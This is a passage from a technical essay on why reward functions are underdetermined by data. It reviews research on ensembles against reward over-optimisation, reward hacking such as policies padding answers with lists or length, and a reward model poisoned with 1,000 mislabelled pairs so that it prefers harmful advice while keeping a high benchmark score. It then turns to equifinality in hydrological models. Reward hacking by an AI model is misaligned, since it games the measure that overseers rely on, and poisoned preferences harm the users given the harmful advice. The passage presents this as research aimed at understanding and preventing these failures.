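Coste and colleagues followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues, and in some experiments reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, they saw no over-optimisation with either pessimistic rule, but the plain average led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be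 twenty times larger to prevent over-optimisation, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, and their results are less encouraging. They had reward models pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred that summary to one from the starting model. It did so 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model made the pick, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90 per cent with an ensemble from five. But pretraining five models is expensive, and even that ensemble did not prevent reward hacking.

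In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of answers were lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against each of three individual ensemble members had the same effect. Likewise, policies trained to summarise Reddit posts wrote summaries about twice as long as before, and policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers.

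An ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share, because the pessimistic rules treat agreement as evidence that the score is right. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues use a reward model as the true reward, and other reward models may imitate it more easily than they imitate human judgement.

The model that evaluates the policy can also share these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues first used a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. When they used a separate language model that was not trained on those preferences, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

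### Evidence from 2026

The preceding examples involve learned reward models, but a program that checks answers can also leave ties. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, prove this for a checker that requires answers in a particular format. Suppose every training prompt asks for the answer in a box, and some prompts in use ask for a different format. One policy follows whatever format the prompt requests, and another always uses a box. Both get the highest possible reward in training. If prompts with the new format make up a share $m$ of those in use, and the best and worst rewards differ by $\Delta$, the two policies' average rewards in use differ by

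$$m \times \Delta.$$

With $m = 0.2$ and rewards of 0 or 1, the difference is 0.2. The proof is simple. It shows that the training reward can't distinguish the two policies, but not which one training will return.

Tang and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about images and then rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. With the wording used in training, reinforcement learning raised one model's score on a visual mathematics test from 68.4 to 70.1 per cent. With rephrased instructions, training lowered its score from 69.6 to 65.7 per cent. When they trained with five versions of the instructions, rephrasing lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

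These figures are averages over three training runs. They show that the narrow training data caused a problem, but not whether all the runs failed in the same way or runs with equal training rewards behaved differently. An ordinary mismatch between training and use could explain the same results.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model to stand in for the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the policy was below 0.4 in every case, and sometimes negative. Results were similar when a separate language model judged the policies. In these experiments, accuracy was a poor guide to policy improvement even among reward models that differed in accuracy.

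Shang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some errors are harmless or even helpful. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, the policy's internal score for an answer $y$, which determines how probable the answer is, changes at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $V$ is the average reward. Suppose the best answer earns 1 point and has a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.1, and all the others earn −1. The average reward is then about −0.82, and the internal score of the mediocre answer initially rises 89 times as fast as that of the best one. The policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 removes the trap, and the policy learns the best answer sooner.

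Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect training. This doesn't contradict the example of the one bad answer in a thousand, because the proof only covers answers below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

The researchers tried a modified measure of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answers still score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement was also below 0.4. The measure depends on the policy, so a developer can't evaluate a reward model once and rely on the result for every policy.

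Puri and Prakash (October 2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, showed that a small amount of new preference data can change a reward model's behaviour well beyond the topic of that data. They further trained two widely available reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance. In every pair, the label marked harmful advice as better than sound advice.

They then tested the reward models on seven areas of advice that were not in the new data, including law, careers and home safety. Before this training, one of the two models never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards, it did so in 86.0 per cent of the pairs when trained on medical data and 97.3 per cent when trained on financial data. Its score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 83.8 to 78.5 and 79.0 respectively. Both altered versions still scored higher than the other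 reward model did before this training (77.9). A developer choosing by overall score between either altered version and that original model would therefore have chosen the one that preferred harmful advice.

Puri and Prakash also trained a version on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the more polite one. It preferred harmful advice in 9.5 per cent of the test pairs, so any further training seems to have done some damage, but the damage here was far smaller. The effect was also weaker on open-ended questions, such as what someone would do as ruler of the world. The version trained on financial data preferred the harmful answer to these questions 37 per cent of the time, and the version trained on medical data did so 17 per cent of the time.

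The medical pairs in this experiment are consistent with two rules, preferring harmful advice about medicine and preferring harmful advice in general. Training produced behaviour much closer to the general rule, although nothing in the data required it. The experiment didn't, however, compare models with equal scores.

### What decides between the ties

In small models, researchers can often work out exactly how training selects one of several solutions with equal scores. In the two-feature example and the epidemic model, the starting values determined the result. In large networks, the seed experiments show that the starting point and pretraining affect the result, but developers can't use them to predict which behaviour a particular seed will produce.

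Another influence is a tendency towards simple solutions. Puri and Prakash cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who studied language models that become broadly harmful after training on narrow harmful data and found that a model can learn a narrow solution if an added penalty discourages other changes. Without the penalty, training favours the general solution, which fits the data better for weight changes of the same overall size and is less sensitive to small disturbances. This seems a plausible explanation for the reward models too, but none of these studies tested it on them.

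Simple solutions aren't necessarily safe. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network with one fixed random layer and one trained layer. Training from zero finds a simple solution, in the sense that it has the smallest trained weights that fit the data. Two such networks with different random layers have nearly the same error on ordinary data. Yet for either network, there is a small shift in the inputs that triples its error and hardly affects the other's.

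Retraining with new seeds also explores only part of the compatible set. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models at once and added a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same small changes in the input. A further penalty kept the models from relying on patterns that don't occur in natural images. Three models trained this way to answer questions about photographs gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the pictures. The method also found useful features that ordinary training had missed. Several ordinary runs may therefore agree only because they share the same tendencies.

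Teney and colleagues conclude that when models score equally on familiar data, a developer needs something else to choose among them, such as tests under new conditions or knowledge of the subject.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used doctors' knowledge in this way in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They trained models on the records of 85,432 patients with prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both predicted that, all else equal, survival sometimes improves at a more advanced stage of the disease, but the two gave quite different curves. Vallon and colleagues asked clinicians which features should only ever raise or only ever lower the chance of survival, and built the answers into the tree model as constraints. They report that this brought the model into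 line with clinical experience without reducing its accuracy. Such a rule is easy to impose because cancer stage is a single number and the clinicians could say in which direction the prediction should move.

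## When a second measurement narrows the choice, and when it does not

The clinicians already knew which way cancer stage should move the prediction. When nobody has that kind of knowledge, a developer can try measuring something else.

### Why two measurements should be better than one

Let $C_1$ be the compatible set for one measurement and $C_2$ the compatible set for another. If the true setting $\theta^*$ fits both measurements, it lies in both sets, so

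$$\theta^* \in C_1 \cap C_2 \subseteq C_1.$$

The overlap contains the true setting and can't be larger than either set. In the two-feature example, the auditor's scores for tasks that fooled the reviewer narrow the line of compatible settings to the true one, (3, 0).

The argument fails if the developer is wrong about how either measurement is produced. If the reviewer scores those tasks instead and the developer treats the scores as facts, the only setting left is (0, 3), which is wrong. In other cases, the two sets of settings may not overlap at all. Even if both sets contain the true setting, the overlap can be nearly as large as either set, because the two measurements may leave the same questions unresolved.

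These failures are hard to detect when the target is a human preference. They are easier to study in models of rivers or the atmosphere, where several instruments can measure the same physical quantity and researchers can simulate data from known settings.

### Equifinality

Hydrologists have worked with large compatible sets for decades. Their models predict river flow from rainfall, and many different parameter settings usually match the same flow record about equally well. The hydrologist Keith Beven calls this equifinality, and has argued since the 1990s that modellers should expect it. In *A calibration framework for high-resolution hydrological models*, Sun, Hernández and colleagues (2020) point out that if many parameters interact, equifinality occurs even with perfect data and a perfect model. A change in one parameter can then cancel the effect of a change in another.

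Most calibration methods return one best setting. In 1992, Beven and Binley proposed an alternative, generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE). The modeller draws many settings at random, runs the model with each, and discards those that match the observations worse than a chosen standard. The modeller then makes predictions with all the remaining settings, which are called the behavioural set. The range of these predictions shows how much uncertainty remains after using the observations.

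Other methods try to shrink the set of parameter values that fit the data. In a test on simulated data with 134 parameters, Sun and colleagues started from plausible ranges, searched most finely among the parameters with the largest effects, and narrowed the ranges in stages. This gave more realistic values than an ordinary search, but some of the information came from the initial ranges rather than the observations.

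Errors in the data make it harder to narrow the choice. Beven (2026), in *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences*, expects different kinds of observation to favour different models of the same catchment, the area that drains into a river. Janssen and Yang (2026), in *Beware of Complexity Bias*, describe how parts of a model can be active only some of the time, such as a snow component that operates below a certain temperature. If calibration raises that temperature, the component is active more often, and the model has more freedom to fit random errors. The true setting may then fit slightly worse than a more flexible one, so a modeller who keeps only the best-fitting settings may discard it.

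### Twelve Australian catchments

Pool, Fowler and colleagues (2026) write in *Multivariate calibration can increase simulated discharge uncertainty and model equifinality* that the assumption that the two sets overlap is "rarely mentioned, let alone explicitly tested". They tested it in twelve Australian catchments in five climate zones.

They used SIMHYD, a simple model with seven parameters. It passes each day's rain through three stores, which represent water on vegetation, in the soil and in the ground. Water reaches the river by running over the surface (overland flow), moving through the soil (interflow) or seeping from groundwater (baseflow).

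For each catchment, Pool and colleagues drew 100,000 random settings and compared the model's output with records of river flow and evaporation. (Evaporation here includes the water that plants release.) They kept the 100 settings that best matched the flow, the 100 that best matched the evaporation, and the 100 with the best combined score. If $O_Q$ is the score for flow and $O_E$ the score for evaporation, with 1 for a perfect match, the combined score is

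$$1 - \sqrt{(1-O_Q)^2 + (1-O_E)^2}.$$

Adding the evaporation data greatly improved the match with evaporation and only slightly worsened the match with flow. But the 100 settings selected using both disagreed more about flow than the 100 selected using flow alone. The average gap between the highest and lowest flow predictions grew in 11 of the 12 catchments, and the increase tended to be larger for low flows.

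The settings also differed more in how they routed water to the river. Pool and colleagues plotted each setting's mix of overland flow, interflow and baseflow on a triangle divided into 100 cells, and measured the share of the triangle that the 100 settings covered. In the Litchfield catchment, this share rose from 14 to 41 per cent when they added evaporation data. It rose in ten of the twelve catchments, by 2 to 27 percentage points. In Cow Bay, the only catchment where the flow predictions became more certain, it fell by 22 points. Even there, some of the new mixes were not among the old ones, contrary to what the intersection argument implies.

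Pool and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the settings that fit the flow did not overlap with those that fit the evaporation. In Litchfield, the settings chosen to fit flow produced mainly interflow and baseflow, while those chosen to fit evaporation produced a lot of overland flow. In eleven of the twelve catchments, the two groups of settings formed separate clouds when plotted on at least one pair of parameters. In the other, Robson Creek, they separated only when plotted on three parameters.

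Selecting by a combined score yields 100 settings whether or not the clouds overlap. Suppose one setting scores 0.9 on flow and 0.3 on evaporation, another scores 0.3 and 0.9, and a compromise scores 0.6 on both. The formula gives the two lopsided settings 0.29 each and the compromise 0.43, so the compromise ranks higher even though it fits neither record well. In the real catchments, many of the selected settings were such compromises, spread across and between the two clouds. The same can happen when a developer combines conflicting criteria for an AI system's answers into one score.

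Separate acceptance thresholds would have exposed the conflict. If a setting must score at least 0.8 on both flow and evaporation, all three settings in the example fail. In the real data, no setting was in the top 100 for both measurements, so a rule that required both would have accepted none. Pool and colleagues suspect that other researchers have also found no acceptable settings and changed their methods until some passed, which would explain why so few papers report the problem.

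### Is the best 100 a fair test?

In the published peer review, a referee objected that Pool and colleagues had defined acceptable settings by rank, without saying how well those settings performed. Perhaps the top 1,000 would have done almost as well and led to a different conclusion.

Ranking settings by their combined score on two measurements can widen the range of a parameter that one measurement had narrowed. Suppose a perfect model has two parameters between 0 and 1, one affecting only flow and the other only evaporation, and the true value of both is 0.5. Of 100,000 random settings, the 100 best for flow have a flow parameter within about 0.0005 of the truth. If errors are proportional to distance from the truth, the 100 with the best combined score fill a circle with a radius of about 0.018. This makes the range of the flow parameter about 36 times as wide, although the model is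 right and both measurements are consistent with the truth. Only about one such experiment in ten would have any setting that is among the 100 best for flow and also among the 100 best for evaporation.

So wider flow predictions and the lack of a shared setting don't by themselves show that the measurements conflict. The separate clouds are better evidence. In the calculation, the best settings for flow and for evaporation form two strips that cross at the true setting, so outlines drawn around them would overlap. In eleven of the real catchments, the outlines did not overlap for at least one pair of parameters. In eight catchments, across all 100,000 settings, those that did better on flow tended to do worse on evaporation, a relationship the calculation would not produce.

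Pool and colleagues acknowledge that a looser standard might have made the clouds overlap. But they would have had to accept settings that fit the data less well, and the range of parameter values grew quickly as they kept more settings.

### Finding out what is wrong

If two sets don't overlap, the fault may lie in either measurement or in the model. Pool and colleagues could investigate this because they had two independent sources of evaporation data: a satellite-based estimate and data from flux towers, which measure the water vapour that moving air carries past their instruments.

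Satellite-based estimates of evaporation cover a whole catchment, but their totals can be badly wrong. Tower measurements are more accurate but cover only the area around each tower, and some towers stood outside the catchments. To reduce the effect of these errors, the evaporation score used only how evaporation varied over time, not the total.

The results were similar with the satellite data and the tower data. If errors in the satellite data had caused the conflict, it should have disappeared when the tower data were used instead. Errors in the river gauges would probably differ from station to station, but the problem appeared across the twelve catchments. Pool and colleagues therefore think the model's structure is the likely cause, perhaps its treatment of soil water. A developer who tunes an assistant to be helpful has no comparable pair of instruments, so a conflict between two groups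 of raters would be much harder to explain.

The agreement between the instruments doesn't rule out every other cause, because both analyses used the same selection method. Repeating the experiment with other models to see whether the clouds overlap would test the explanation more directly. Pool and colleagues tested only SIMHYD, and say that finding its exact fault would take a much more detailed analysis.

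### When extra data helped

Other studies have had mixed results. Pool and colleagues cite Gallart and colleagues (2007), who narrowed the range of predicted flows in a catchment in the Catalan Pyrenees by adding groundwater levels. Lamb and colleagues (1998) also added groundwater levels, in a Norwegian catchment, but the range became wider. Blazkova and colleagues (2002) added maps of waterlogged ground in a Czech catchment and found no significant improvement.

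Several further studies found that extra data left fewer acceptable settings. Hartman and colleagues (2017), for example, scored river flow and water quality separately. When each score has its own threshold, however, this is bound to happen, because an extra requirement can only remove settings. A smaller set is an improvement only if the remaining settings are closer to the truth.

Modellers can check this by predicting something they did not use in calibration. Dembélé and colleagues (2020), in the Volta Basin, and Mei and colleagues (2023), in the United States, found that adding one variable to the calibration could also make simulations of unused variables more realistic. But Janssen and Yang list five studies, including that of Mei and colleagues, that added snow cover or soil moisture data. In all five, predictions of river flow in new periods stayed about the same or got worse. So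 a second measurement can make a model more realistic in some respects without improving the prediction its users care about.

### A test with known parameters

Nobody knows the true parameters of a real catchment. Paul and Proistosescu (2026), in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, avoided this difficulty by simulating their observations with a model of a single column of the atmosphere over the Southern Great Plains in the United States. They treated the default values of 31 parameters, which control clouds, convection and airborne particles, as the truth, then ran the model and tried to recover those values from its output. The true values therefore fit every measurement exactly.

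They tried 100 random settings, then 500, and used a fast statistical approximation of the model to test 10,000 more. The best settings reproduced the simulated clouds almost perfectly, but most of their parameter values were far from the truth. The average error was about 0.3 to 0.4, apparently as a share of each parameter's allowed range. That is not much better than random guessing, which would be off by 0.25 on average if the true value were in the middle of the range and by 0.5 if it were at one end.

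Paul and Proistosescu combined seven kinds of measurement, including temperature, humidity, cloud cover and radiation. They also replaced time averages with the full record at every height, and lengthened the record from 15 days to as many as 120. The extra data did not solve the problem, because the best settings still had parameter values scattered across their ranges.

The search may explain part of this. Even 10,000 random settings are sparse when there are 31 parameters, so probably none was close to the true one. But settings far from the truth still matched the data almost perfectly. Many parameters have little effect on any of the seven measurements, so combining the measurements adds little information about them.

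*A Physics–ML Multi-Fidelity Strategy for Earth System Model Parameter Optimization* (2026) describes a similar test, with 17 searches from different starting guesses. Settings with a loss within 3 per cent of the best still varied widely.

Paul and Proistosescu had more success with a Bayesian method, which estimates how probable different parameter values are instead of choosing one best setting. For the nine parameters with the largest effects, the average error fell to between 0.1 and 0.2, though this is not quite comparable with the earlier figure, which also covered parameters that hardly affect the output. Measurements of cloud cover at each height were also much more informative about the parameters than measurements of radiation.

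For one parameter, which sets how much warmer a rising parcel of air is than its surroundings, the method still produced a narrow range of values far from the true one when fitted to cloud cover or humidity. Paul and Proistosescu suspect that interactions with other parameters caused the error.

### Neural networks that choose physical parameters

When a simple model fits badly, modellers can make it more flexible. A popular way is to have a neural network set a physical model's parameters and change them from day to day. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the network finds the true parameters or just some way to fit the flow.

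The researchers first generated artificial flow data from a model with one water store and three parameters, whose true values were 0.8, 1.2 and 24. When the network controlled a model with the same structure, it recovered all three values and kept them almost constant. When the researchers added an unnecessary fourth parameter, the network set it to zero and still recovered the others. But when they gave the model the wrong rule for how water leaves the store, the network varied the parameters over time to compensate. The predicted flow was still nearly perfect, so the fit alone didn't reveal the error.

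They then used real flow data from 671 river basins in Great Britain to test three physical models: a conventional one, one with only a single store, and a deliberately absurd one called Nonsense. In Nonsense, rain first enters the deep store that normally feeds the river slowly, then moves up through the soil. In five basins they studied closely, all three models reached very similar accuracy once a neural network controlled their parameters. Across all the basins, none of them did better than a neural network with no physical model.

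In one basin, the network effectively removed parts of the Nonsense model. It kept the capacity of one store almost equal to the water already in it, so any additional water went straight through. The model predicted the river well, but anyone who interpreted that store as real soil would have been misled.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also measured how much the network's internal state varied, to gauge how much the network was compensating for the physical model. In 91 per cent of the basins, the state varied least when there was no physical model. But low variation doesn't prove that a physical model is right. Among the three combined models, Nonsense had the lowest median variation, apparently because the network could easily turn it into something more useful.

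In these experiments, the network recovered the parameters when the physical model could represent the true process and the data contained no noise. When the physical model was wrong, the network only fitted the flow. The network's flexibility could also make a second measurement less useful as a test. Pool and colleagues discovered the conflict between flow and evaporation because SIMHYD's fixed parameters could not fit both well. A network that changed those parameters every day might have fitted both and hidden the conflict. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues trained their models only on flow, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

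Beven thinks the networks were compensating for errors in the data as well as in the physical models. He also argues that deep learning does not solve equifinality, because a network has so many adjustable weights that other combinations will probably fit nearly as well. He knew of no study in hydrology that had looked for them.

Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues have since done something close to this in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026). They studied a model of the global water and carbon cycles in which neural networks supply the physical parameters. The training data include total evaporation but not how much of it comes from plants. When they trained ten copies that differed only in their random seed, the plants' share varied by only 0.031 between copies. This agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the data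 almost determine the share.

They then trained ten copies with an added term that pushed the copies' estimates of plant evaporation apart. They changed the training algorithm so that, to a first approximation, this push did not affect how well each copy fitted the observations. The plants' share now varied by 0.491, yet every copy fitted the test data better than the worst of the ordinary copies. The true ambiguity may be greater, because the method finds only a lower bound.

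A search like this can also help researchers decide what to measure next. Another record of total evaporation would probably exclude few of the ten copies, because they already agree on the total. But if their estimates of the plants' share were evenly spread, a direct measurement of that share accurate to within 0.1 would exclude more than half of them.

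## Feedback that narrows the set of possible rewards

Mathematicians have already worked out where the compatible rewards differ, so a developer who learns a reward function does not have to search for the ambiguity as the modellers did. The developer can look for feedback that targets a known ambiguity, such as a shaping term or an unknown constant.

### Watching an expert in more than one environment

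In the earlier example, the support assistant earns 10 points for solving a ticket and nothing for diagnosing it. Potential shaping changed this to 4 points for the diagnosis and 6 for the solution. An expert might also be able to pass an undiagnosed ticket to a colleague and earn 6 points at once. Without discounting, diagnosing and then solving the ticket earns 10 points under either reward function, so the expert does that and the developer learns nothing about which function is right.

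Now suppose the same expert works under a discount factor of 0.5, so that a point earned one step later counts half. Under the original reward, diagnosing and solving the ticket is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ points, so the expert passes it on. Under the shaped reward, it is worth $4 + 0.5 \times 6 = 7$ points, so the expert diagnoses the ticket. The shaping bonuses cancel only under the discount factor used to compute them, so observing the expert under two discount factors reveals them.

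Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general version in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their expert prefers good actions but keeps some randomness, much like the Boltzmann-rational expert. In one environment, every compatible reward function has the form

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(S')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the observed policy and $V$ can assign any number to each state. A second discount factor gives a second equation of this form with its own free function, and both equations must yield the same reward. With five states and four actions, that makes 20 equations for 10 unknown numbers. If the two settings differ enough, the only remaining freedom is to add the same constant to every reward, which changes nothing in a task that never ends.

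Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments can also be enough to identify the reward when the discount factor stays the same. But this depends on whether the reward is given for an action or for its result. Suppose diagnoses start to fail half the time, and a failed diagnosis closes the ticket. Without discounting, the original reward makes diagnosing worth 5 points. If the shaped reward gives its 4 points for attempting a diagnosis, diagnosing is worth $4 + 0.5 \times 6 = 7$, and the expert's choice again reveals which function is right. If it gives those points for reaching a diagnosis, diagnosing is worth $0.5 \times (4 + 6) = 5$, the same as under the original reward, so the expert's choice doesn't distinguish the two functions.

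Shaping of this last kind preserves the optimal policies in every environment, so no change in the dynamics can expose it. Cao and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action. As the router example showed, that assumption is wrong if people care about what happens next. A developer who doesn't want to assume this needs to vary both the dynamics, which exposes redistribution, and the discount factor, which exposes shaping.

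This can be difficult because nobody can set a person's discount factor. The developer would have to find situations in which the expert's patience differs, and know by how much. The expert must also value the same things in all of these situations.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) reduces the number of demonstrations by letting the learner design the tasks. In the support example, the company could offer the expert a known number of points for passing on a ticket, then raise the offer if the expert still solves it and lower it if not. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so eight choices shrink a range of 2 points to less than 0.01. In general, the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

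If somebody else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward. Amin and colleagues show that the learner can still limit how many times it surprises the person it works for, provided that person demonstrates the right behaviour after each surprise. This is often what the developer needs, since ambiguity about the reward does no harm if no task exposes it.

### Absolute labels beside comparisons

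Language-model developers mostly collect comparisons, which leave a constant open for each prompt. They leave even more open if the reward model also has to learn how much people disagree. Some reward models give each answer an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and treat one person's reward as a draw from the corresponding normal distribution. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then

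$$F\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

Suppose answer A's reward has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, and answer B's has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. The ratio of the difference in averages to the combined standard deviation is 1/5, so A wins 58 per cent of the time. If we multiply all four numbers by ten, the ratio doesn't change and A wins just as often. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* concludes that comparisons determine neither the level of the rewards nor the common scale of the averages and standard deviations. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ between prompts, so the standard deviations don't show which prompts divide people most.

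The proposed remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, for individual answers. One records whether the answer reaches a low standard $\tau_1$, the other whether it reaches a high standard $\tau_2$. If a share $q_1$ of people would say yes to the first and $q_2$ to the second, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the numbers for which $F(z_1) = q_1$ and $F(z_2) = q_2$. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

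These are two equations for two unknowns. Setting the standards at 0 and 1 only chooses the units. If 84 per cent of people find an answer acceptable and 50 per cent find it excellent, $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares for another answer are 69 and 50 per cent, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. People like the two answers equally on average but disagree twice as much about the second answer. One standard would not be enough, because 84 per cent acceptance fits both an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 2.

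The researchers first tested this on artificial data with known rewards. Comparisons alone did not recover the averages and standard deviations, but comparisons with anchors did. The model with anchors still performed clearly better with up to 40 per cent of the anchor labels corrupted.

The tests on real preferences used no human anchors, since existing data sets rarely include them. Instead, either Skywork, a published reward model, or one of two DeepSeek language models scored every answer, and the two standards were set at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, for reward models with 8 billion parameters. The last column is the accuracy of the model that supplied the anchors.

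| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer2 | Anchor source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 72.6% | 87.1% | – |
| With standard deviation, no anchors | 78.3% | 88.2% | – |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 88.8% | 86.1% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 87.6% | 81.7% |

Anchors helped on one data set and made little difference on the other. On another test, PPE-P, they added at most 1.4 points in either case. I doubt that identification explains the gains. The anchor labels also pass on the judgement of a capable model, and a plain Bradley–Terry model might have learned just as much from them, but the experiments did not test this. The labels also do not meet the condition in the proof, which requires the share of people who would accept each answer. A single judge's score, cut at two points,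 contains no information about how much people disagree.

The learned standard deviation was useful. Favouring answers with a low standard deviation gave better results when choosing the best of up to 64 answers. In reinforcement learning, policies trained with anchors kept their quality, while policies trained with the standard deviation but no anchors soon got worse. A separate reward model measured quality in both tests, so the results have the same weakness as those of the ensemble experiments that used a reward model as the truth.

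### When to throw the absolute level away

Absolute labels are only useful across prompts if people apply the same standard to every prompt. Often they don't. Raters may mark answers to difficult questions more harshly, or one strict rater may have marked all the answers to a particular prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study a developer who has numerical scores and must decide whether to fit the scores themselves or the differences between answers to the same prompt. They model the average score as

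$$f(x,a) + b(x),$$

where $f$ is what the developer wants to learn about answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $b$ is an offset that all answers to that prompt share.

Suppose an easy question has two answers with 1 and 2 units of detail, which score 8 and 9 points. A hard question has two answers with 3 and 4 units of detail, which score 3 and 4 points. For both questions, one more unit of detail adds one point. But a straight line fitted to all four scores has a slope of −1.8, so a reward model fitted this way would pick the worse answer to each question. Collecting more scores with the same pattern would not change the slope. A model fitted to the difference in scores between answers to the same question gets the correct slope of 1, because subtracting the scores removes the effect of the question's difficulty.

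The same cancellation leaves Bradley–Terry scores with an unknown constant for each prompt, which the data can't determine. Here it is useful because it removes a source of error. But a developer who needs an absolute threshold can't discard the offset and has to make sure that the labels follow one standard.

Even for ranking, fitting differences isn't always better than fitting raw scores. Suppose there are no offsets and nearly all answers to the same prompt are equally detailed, but detail varies a lot between prompts. The differences are then mostly noise, while the raw scores show clearly how much detail is worth. Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for both methods with linear reward models and find that either bound can be lower. The bound for raw scores includes an error from the offsets that more data does not remove. The bound for differences avoids this error but can be much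 larger when informative pairs are rare.

Their simulation with 200 situations and eight actions in each followed this pattern. Without offsets, fitting raw scores did better than fitting differences in all eight versions of the problem, as long as the data contained some informative pairs. With few such pairs, fitting differences became the better method as the researchers increased the offsets.

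They also trained linear scorers on the internal representations of a small language model, using 800 prompts and scores from three published reward models. They measured regret, here meaning how far the chosen answer fell short of the best one available. Fitting differences gave significantly lower regret for all three reward models when each prompt had 64 or more scored answers. With 512, the reductions were 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 per cent. Few developers could pay people to score 64 answers to the same prompt, so the result mainly applies to machine-generated labels.

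### Comparisons over several objectives

Comparisons can also be hard because the options are good in different ways. If one route is faster and another is safer, an annotator may not want to say either is better. Developers usually discard such pairs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* treats the refusal as data and offers annotators four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable.

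Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between two options, with one number for each of $d$ objectives. In the proposed model, each label gets a score, and a label's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The scores for "first" and "second" are plus and minus half the sum of the differences. "Equal" has a constant score. The score for "incomparable" is

$$\gamma \sqrt{d}\,\operatorname{std}(\delta) + \beta,$$

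where $\operatorname{std}(\delta)$ is the standard deviation of the differences. It is large when one option wins clearly on one objective and loses clearly on another. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly such conflicts push annotators towards this label, and $\beta$ sets how often they use it anyway.

The labels therefore depend only on the sum and spread of the differences. With unlimited and sufficiently varied data, a developer can recover the total reward of every option, up to the usual constant. The number of objectives determines what else the developer can recover.

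Suppose the first option is 3 points better than the second on speed and 1 point worse on safety. These differences have a sum of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Both figures would be the same if the first option were 1 point worse on speed and 3 points better on safety, so the developer can't tell from the labels which objective is which. The labels also don't determine how severe the conflict is. Differences of 5 and −3 have the same sum and twice the standard deviation, but halving $\gamma$ exactly offsets the increase. The developer could resolve the first ambiguity, but not the second, by asking one extra question about which option is safer.

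With three objectives the ambiguity is much worse. Suppose one option is 3 points better than the other on the first objective and equal on the other two, so that nobody has a reason to object to it. The differences are (3, 0, 0). The differences (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and the same spread, so annotators who follow the model would give the four labels with the same probabilities, even though the option is now worse on one objective. Infinitely many other combinations also fit, and they correspond to rotating or reflecting the objectives while keeping their sum fixed.

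A developer who only wants the policy with the highest total reward isn't affected. With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones, though perhaps not the same weighting. With three objectives, this holds when the weights are nearly equal, and for other weights the paper gives only an upper bound on the loss. If a company wants to give safety more weight than speed, it needs separate feedback on each objective.

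Even the partial identification requires more varied data. If the reward depends on $k$ features of an option, ordinary comparisons need pairs that differ in at least $k$ independent ways. Here the number is $k(k+1)/2$, or 55 instead of 10 for ten features. Training is also harder. The paper proves that no model with the desired behaviour has a convex loss, so training can stop at a local optimum. The results also assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are, and that annotators choose "incomparable" because the objectives conflict, not because they are tired or confused. The results are mathematical, illustrated with a small grid world, so we don't know how well real annotators fit the model.

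### Repairing a hand-written reward

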